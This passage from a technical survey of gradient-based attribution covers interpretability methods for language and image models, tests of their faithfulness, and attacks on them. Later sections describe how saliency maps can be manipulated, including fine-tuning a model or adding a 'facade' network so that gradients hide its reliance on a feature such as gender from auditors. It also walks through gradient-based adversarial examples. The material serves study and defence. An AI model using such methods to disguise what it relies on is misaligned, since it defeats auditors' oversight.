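where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. This term measures how much the gradient itself changes over the course of the swap. One might expect the change to come from the component's own activation function, but the curvature of that function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network ($r = 0.04$). Most of the error arises in the layers after the component. In GPT-2, for example, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

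The errors are also concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. A few exact swaps could therefore remove most of the error, if the investigator knows where to make them.

### Repairs with Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients handles saturation here for the same reason as in the previous section's one-ReLU example. The second prompt serves as the baseline, and the investigator averages the gradient over the values between the two prompts.

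Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to the search for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections to consider. Hanna and colleagues blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. The score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

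$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the two prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' embeddings, $L$ is the loss, and $\partial z_v$ refers to the input of component $v$. Five steps ($m = 5$) were enough. Each step covers all the connections, so the method takes about five times as long as plain attribution patching. On six simple language tasks, its circuits reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 Small at least as well as circuits found with the plain gradient, although circuits found with exact swaps sometimes did better. The path runs between two real prompts instead of starting from zero vectors, which may be why Integrated Gradients works better here than in the tests of Liu and colleagues.

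A more precise version moves one head's activation at a time from its old value to its new one, but this requires a separate series of backward passes for each head. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task on an 8-billion-parameter model. They instead estimate the term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ with one additional backward pass and add it to the original estimate. For large swaps, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

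| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | Not run | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | Not run | 48.7% |

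Both repairs nearly eliminate the error on the name task but leave most of it on factual recall. Zhang and Wang count 10 backward passes per head for five correction steps, the same as for 10 steps of Integrated Gradients. The correction therefore saves computation by using fewer steps or by correcting only some of the heads. On GPT-2, correcting only the heads with a large second-order term brought 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation. However, using a single step on the name task with Pythia-410M raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the swap was too large for the approximation.

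### Circuit tracing

Attribution patching scores components such as heads and neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks before computing any gradients. The substitute uses "features" instead of neurons, and only about a hundred features are active at each token. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or numbers ending in 6.

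For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the original MLP. The resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the original output, and within it each feature's input is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

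$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $h_t$ is the input to $t$. A backward pass from $t$ supplies the derivative, with the gradient blocked at every nonlinear operation. This is again gradient times input, but because the frozen model is linear between features, the scores are exact and the connections into a feature add up to its input. Ameisen and colleagues then discard the weaker connections and draw the rest as a graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

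The linear approximation no longer introduces error, but the substitute model does. Without the corrections for individual prompts, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Even when their outputs are identical, the two models may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92.

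Because the method freezes the attention weights, the graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention weights fixed in most of these checks, so those checks can't reveal effects that work by changing attention.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces circuits without training a substitute, by applying a gradient method called RelP to the model's own neurons. The forward pass runs as usual, but the backward pass treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants. For example, Llama's activation function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as fixed, so the slope is $\sigma(x)$, and slope times input equals the function's actual output. RelP also freezes attention weights and normalisation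 factors, and halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied, so that the scores still add up from layer to layer.

RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for Integrated Gradients, and RelP gave better results in almost all their comparisons. They tested it on whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers set all the others to their average values.

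In their main case study, Arora and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 of them by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, so the test did not confirm that group's role. In most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

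A person still has to do much of the interpretation, since a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons to read, and Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. But the method needs only the model's weights and gradients, so anyone with an open-weight model can use it without paying to train a substitute.

### The Jacobian lens

The methods so far start from a particular output and trace it back. The Jacobian lens starts from an internal vector and estimates which words that vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one table for each layer $\ell$:

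$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $t' \ge t$. The average covers all such pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. Averaging is meant to isolate a vector's general tendency to bring up a word, because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix that tendency with how the model uses the vector in that prompt.

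To read a vector $h_\ell$ with the Jacobian lens, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final steps, which turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. The two methods give nearly the same readings in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives sensible readings in earlier layers. The tuned lens instead uses a table for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer.

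Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens's readings by changing the model's internal vector. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the lens, so they measured how much of the vector lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model then output "6", the number of legs on an ant.

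They repeated the test on 50 questions with a similar unstated step, replacing the true intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer. If the concept swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

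The lens can miss a concept that the model uses. It has directions only for words that are single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the part of an activation it can describe never accounts for more than 10% of the variation. It can also show a concept that plays no part in the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether they asked the model to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

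## How well gradient explanations show what a model uses

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model relies on. Readers can't judge faithfulness by looking at a saliency map, because a map that highlights the object looks right whether or not the network used the object. The correct map for an ordinary trained network is unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they damage the network to see whether the map changes, or build a task for which they know the correct map.

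### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of a trained network should differ from a map of the same network with random weights. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and continuing until every layer was random. After each layer, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

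Randomizing a model's weights changed its plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also stayed the same. These maps can't help anyone debug a model, since a broken model would produce the same picture. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar images.

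For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible whatever the gradients are. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

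In a second test they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the shape of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

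Later work questioned how much a failed check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes part of the result to the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to the object, so their maps will look alike. The paper therefore uses pictures with two parts, only one of which matters for the task. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the check on these pictures. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results depend on the randomisation method.

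These criticisms leave intact the basic idea that a map must depend on the model to explain it, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself stresses. But a failed sanity check applies only to the combination of method, network and task tested. Passing is also weak evidence that a map explains the model, because arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would pass too.

### Hiding pixels and retraining

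A more demanding test asks whether the highlighted pixels are the informative ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, computed the gradients of a trained network for every picture in a dataset and ranked the pixels of each picture by the size of their gradients. They then made two masked copies of the dataset. One kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each picture and set the rest to zero, and the other kept only the bottom $k$ per cent. Finally they trained a new network of the same design on each copy and compared the accuracies:

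$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

A positive value means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the category, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Without retraining, a network trained only on whole pictures may fail on masked ones simply because they differ from its training data.

The values were positive for small networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they were mostly no better than for a random ranking. For residual networks on two sets of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-category version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels that a saliency map would show as brightest were less useful for classification than the darkest ones. Networks trained adversarially, meaning on adversarial examples made against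 the network as it learns, had positive values on all four datasets, and training with a larger perturbation budget made the values larger.

The negative values are only indirect evidence about the original network. The retrained networks show how much information the remaining pixels hold, but the original may have used other pixels. The shape of the blacked-out region could also reveal the category. Shah and colleagues accept that retraining can't settle the matter unless they know which features the original network uses, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they knew this.

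Each BlockMNIST picture stacks two square blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the category, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every picture. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction, so the networks relied on the digit. But the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

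Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", where the gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they put the digit at the top of every picture, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified case where each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five numbers is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at the first five positions and zero at the last five. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

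Arguably the gradient isn't wrong, because the network would respond to a signal at one of the other four positions, even though it isn't using them for this input. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the simplified case, where the unused positions are exactly zero, but it isn't guaranteed to work for BlockMNIST, where the second block contains a pattern.

### Gradients that have nothing to do with the prediction

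Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to each logit's gradient, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. Suppose a classifier with two categories has logits $S_1 = 2x_1$ and $S_2 = 0$. The gradient of $S_1$ is $(2, 0)$, which correctly shows that only $x_1$ matters. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to $(2, 5)$, so $x_2$ looks more important than $x_1$ although it has no effect on either probability.

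This is a problem for most of the image methods described so far, which differentiate a single logit. Training doesn't prevent it, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. A partial remedy is to differentiate a quantity in which $g$ cancels, such as the loss or the difference between two logits. Nanda's measure for attribution patching is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so this trick doesn't affect it.

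Loss gradients also have weaknesses. Adding a tiny, fast ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$, which is 10 when $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so other influences easily outweigh it.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation for why the logit gradients of ordinary networks often outline the object, even though logit gradients can be arbitrary. They suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this implicit model. To test this, they trained versions of one network to fit the data distribution better or worse. They used each version's gradients to rank pixels by relevance, deleted the lowest-ranked ones, and measured how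 much accuracy fell. The gradients of the better-fitting versions identified the irrelevant pixels best. This held even when the pixels were deleted from the ordinary network's inputs, where those gradients worked better than the ordinary network's own. A map that explains a network better than the network's own gradient probably reflects the data more than the network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained to fit the data distribution better.

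### Impossibility theorems

Integrated Gradients was supposed to be more dependable than the plain gradient because it satisfies stated conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two such conditions, completeness and linearity, can make a method useless for some common questions. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

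The user in their theorem has a question about the model's behaviour near one input, such as whether raising a loan applicant's income a little would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between the two answers. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer when one behaviour is true, and the specificity the lowest when the other is. For any rule the user might apply,

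$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves this much.

The one-ReLU network from the discussion of Integrated Gradients shows why. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, and its score at $x = 2$ is 1. A function that rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$ and falls back to 1 at $x = 2$ has the same score there, because with a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Raising $x$ slightly above 2 would leave the first output unchanged and lower the second, so the score can't be used to tell how the output would respond to a small change.

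The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about, which is nearly always true when the baseline is a black image. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a range of behaviours further away. Large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution gives the right answer.

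The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image test is a little harsh because it treats each pixel as a separate feature, and people rarely use a saliency map to ask about a single pixel.

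Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient gives the correct answer to the sensitivity question for a small enough change. For larger changes, they recommend trying the changes on the model. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change to ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and detects such an effect over 90% of the time. It needs no gradients, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

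Correlated features are a separate problem because equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from one model to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, based on this, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An explanation of one trained network is therefore poor evidence about what another network trained on the same data would use.

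### Measuring faithfulness in language models

Tests of explanations for language models usually remove tokens and measure how the output changes. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in two existing tests of this kind for models that generate text one token at a time. Both tests treat each token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each token with that probability, replaces the others with zero vectors, and checks how close the next-token distribution stays to the original. The comprehensiveness test removes each token with that probability and checks how far the distribution moves.

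A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so it does better even if it ranks the words poorly. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on the test, while plain gradients kept 21 words and scored only 0.087. To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that they average a target $\pi$, and repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

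With the correction, plain gradients beat random scores for sufficiency on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over five datasets, they scored 0.500 against 0.427 on one model and 0.467 against 0.365 on the other. For comprehensiveness, plain gradients were ahead on one model (0.878 against 0.779) and slightly behind on the other (0.490 against 0.499), and on a dataset of short film reviews random scores beat them on both. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for comprehensiveness but not for sufficiency. Most methods did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5.

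These results look much worse than those of Liu and colleagues, who found that gradient methods clearly beat random choices. But Liu and colleagues removed only the highest-scoring tokens, while Huang and Chan's tests depend on the scores of all tokens. Gradients may well find the few most important words without scoring the rest sensibly. Both tests also use zero vectors, which no real text produces, so neither shows exactly how the model treats ordinary input.

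### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the investigator. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can alter a picture imperceptibly so that the network's classification stays the same but the saliency map changes. The attacker first picks a measure of the change in the map, such as how far the scores of its 1,000 brightest pixels have fallen or how far its centre has moved. They then compute the gradient of that measure with respect to the picture, move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the measure, and clip any change that exceeds the allowed size. After repeating these steps 300 times, the attacker keeps the picture with the most altered map among those that the network still classifies as before.

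Computing an attack on a gradient map requires the gradient of a gradient, which in a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere because the slopes are constant between kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, while they compute the attack. The resulting images also change the maps of the original network. The attack altered maps made with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT. An altered map could have serious consequences in medicine, for instance if a doctor uses it to decide where to take a biopsy.

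Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They minimised

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target map, $f$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight that balances the two aims. In this way they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence announcing that it was a fake. They tried six explanation methods on 100 pictures each. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

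Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the surface formed by all the pictures for which the network gives the same output. The gradient at each picture is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, moving 0.016 along the edge turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface, so the gradient turns little over a short step if the surface is nearly flat.

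ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is unbounded. The softplus curve,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

rounds them off, and the bound on the curvature shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. This suggests a defence: leave the classifier alone but compute its explanation from a copy with softplus units, with $\beta$ around 1. Doing so recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. It also made new attacks much less effective when the attacker knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took more computation. The price of either defence is that the map no longer describes exactly the function that made the prediction.

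### Changing both at once

An ordinary adversarial example often gives itself away, because the saliency map changes along with the prediction, and some researchers had proposed maps as a way to detect attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack called ADV² that defeats this check. It looks for a picture within the perturbation budget that minimises

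$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x), m_t\big).$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ outputs the attacker's category $c_t$, and the second is small when the explanation $g$ matches the attacker's map $m_t$. Usually $m_t$ is the map of the unaltered picture, so the explanation looks normal. The attacker needs white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

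Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers and four kinds of explanation: plain gradients, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, a method that masks parts of the picture, and a separate network trained to draw maps. On 1,000 photographs per classifier, the attack produced the chosen category in 96% to 100% of cases. The overlap between the new and original highlighted areas, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was above 0.5. On a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, it was above 0.62 for all four methods. The attack worked about as well when the target map was a random patch unrelated to either category, so the explanation did little to constrain the prediction.

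Plain gradient maps were the hardest to preserve, probably because the attacker has to use the same gradient to change the prediction. Integrated Gradients scores, when computed with the original picture as the baseline, must add up to the change in output. They therefore can't all stay small, but this constraint is too loose to stop the attack.

A more promising defence is to compare several kinds of explanation. An attack designed to preserve the plain gradient map changed that map by an average of only 0.04 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the map from Grad-CAM's forerunner by 0.24. An ordinary attack that ignored explanations changed the forerunner's map by 0.22. However, an attacker who knows which methods the defender uses can try to preserve the maps from all of them, and Zhang and colleagues left that problem for later work. They also trained the map-drawing network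 on ADV² pictures, and it then produced visibly different maps for attacked pictures. This second defence works only for explanation methods that involve training.

### Changing the model

Someone who controls the model doesn't need to alter any inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned standard image classifiers with an extra penalty on their saliency maps. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which applies a similar procedure to other interpretability tools, gives the objective as

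$$\alpha L_F + (1-\alpha) L_M,$$

where $L_F$ is low when the explanation is misleading in the intended way and $L_M$ is low when the outputs match those of the original model. Heo and colleagues misled plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a related method without hurting accuracy. The effect held across the whole validation set, and it carried over to explanation methods that they had not targeted. Comparing several methods is therefore weaker protection against a dishonest developer than against a doctored picture.

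*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) achieves something similar for text without retraining the original model. It trains a small "facade" network that gives every category the same output but has large gradients wherever the developer wants them, and adds its output to that of the original:

$$\tilde f(y\mid x) = f_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x) + g(y\mid x).$$

The facade mostly determines the combined model's gradients, while the original model mostly determines its predictions. This is close to a practical version of Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, with a trained network as the function added to every logit. A developer could use a facade to make a model that relies on an applicant's gender appear to rely on harmless words. An auditor with the full weights might notice the additional network, but would not notice it from the gradients alone.

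### Uses that survive

None of these manipulations changes the model's predictions, so an investigator can get around them by testing the predictions directly. If a model relies on gender, changing "he" to "she" will still change its output, whatever its gradients show. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped laterality markers between X-rays, and Kramár and colleagues recommend doing so with exact swaps after attribution patching. In both cases, gradients were used only to find candidates to test.

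As in attribution patching, the greater risk is that the gradient misses a feature the model uses. Saturation, cancellation or a facade can hide such a feature. Gradients are therefore much better at finding a shortcut than at showing that a model has none. To claim that a model ignores a feature, an investigator has to vary that feature directly over the range that matters.

The plain gradient accurately describes how very small changes to the input affect the output. An attacker with a small perturbation budget needs little more than this, and can check the result immediately by running the model on the altered input. Investigators often want to know something broader.

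## How the same gradient becomes an attack

An attacker can use the same derivatives that make up a saliency map to find the combination of small input changes that does the most damage. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) uses the approximation $f(x+r) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot r$ for both explanation and attack. An attacker chooses the input change $r$ to make the last term as harmful as possible.

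### The most damaging small change

Let $L$ be the loss for the correct category and $g = \nabla_x L$ its input gradient. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. The largest rise that the perturbation budget allows is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_*.$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the gradient, the largest value of $g\cdot\delta$ over all changes $\delta$ of size at most 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states as a lemma that, to first order, the worst attack within a budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_*$. The formula for the dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$.

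| What the budget limits | Most damaging change | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one input (max norm) | Move every input by $\epsilon$, following the sign of its derivative | $\epsilon$ × sum of the $\lvert g_i\rvert$ |
| Euclidean length of the change | Move along the gradient | $\epsilon$ × Euclidean length of $g$ |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Move only the input with the largest derivative | $\epsilon$ × largest $\lvert g_i\rvert$ |

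A max-norm limit of $\epsilon$ lets each input change by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximize every input's contribution to the rise at once. Input $i$ contributes $g_i\delta_i$, which reaches its maximum of $\epsilon\lvert g_i\rvert$ when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier takes four inputs between 0 and 1 and accepts an application if its score is positive. The weights are $(3, -2, 0.5, -0.1)$ and the inputs are $(0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. The score is $0.6 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.55$, so the classifier accepts the application.

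The gradient of the score is the list of weights. Someone using it to explain the decision would rank the inputs by the absolute value of their derivatives, making the first input the most influential and the fourth the least. The fourth input's derivative is 30 times smaller than the first's, so that input would probably not appear in the explanation.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 moves each one against the sign of its derivative. The new input is $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6)$, and the score falls by $0.1 \times (3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.56$ to $-0.01$, so the classifier now rejects the input.

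There are 16 ways to move four inputs up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that flips the decision. If the attacker gets only the fourth sign wrong, the score falls by 0.54 and stays positive at 0.01. A mistake on any other input leaves the score higher. The attacker therefore needs the input that the explanation would have left out. Small derivatives rank low in an explanation, but their effects add up in an attack under the max norm, so many small derivatives can matter as much as a few large ones.

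Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the smallest budget that can flip the decision, here $0.55/5.6 \approx 0.098$. The choice of norm also affects how the attack distributes the change across the inputs. The change above has a Euclidean length of 0.2. A change of the same length directly opposite the gradient would lower the score by 0.73, but it would move the first input by 0.165 and the fourth by only 0.005.

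### Why large inputs are easier to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear models with many inputs. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average absolute size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon mn$. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same as $n$ grows, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

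Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this overstates the growth, because units with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. Standard initialisation makes a typical weight about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a unit with $d$ inputs, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. Suppose a score depends on the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. A step along the signs of the weights changes the score by

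$$d \times \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d} \approx 388\,\epsilon.$$

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is only $\epsilon$. The aligned step therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as typical random noise of the same size, or 2.7 compared with 0.007 when $\epsilon = 0.007$. This helps explain why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested could classify many digits correctly despite heavy noise but failed after a much smaller adversarial change.

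Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks. They prove that the worst first-order rise in the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, almost regardless of the architecture. This holds under every norm in the table if the budget grows with the picture so that the typical change per pixel stays constant. In the proof, the number of routes from input to output grows as layers get wider, but the initial weights shrink just enough to compensate.

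The theorem applies only at initialisation. It assumes that the weights are random and independent, and that half of the ReLUs are off whatever the weights are. Training breaks these assumptions, and the theorem does not cover residual networks even before training. Attacks target trained networks, so the result's practical importance depends on experiments.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks, with equal numbers of weights, at each size. After training, the sum of the absolute derivatives still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not depend on size, because copying pixels adds no information. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way when they shrank real 256 by 256 photographs instead.

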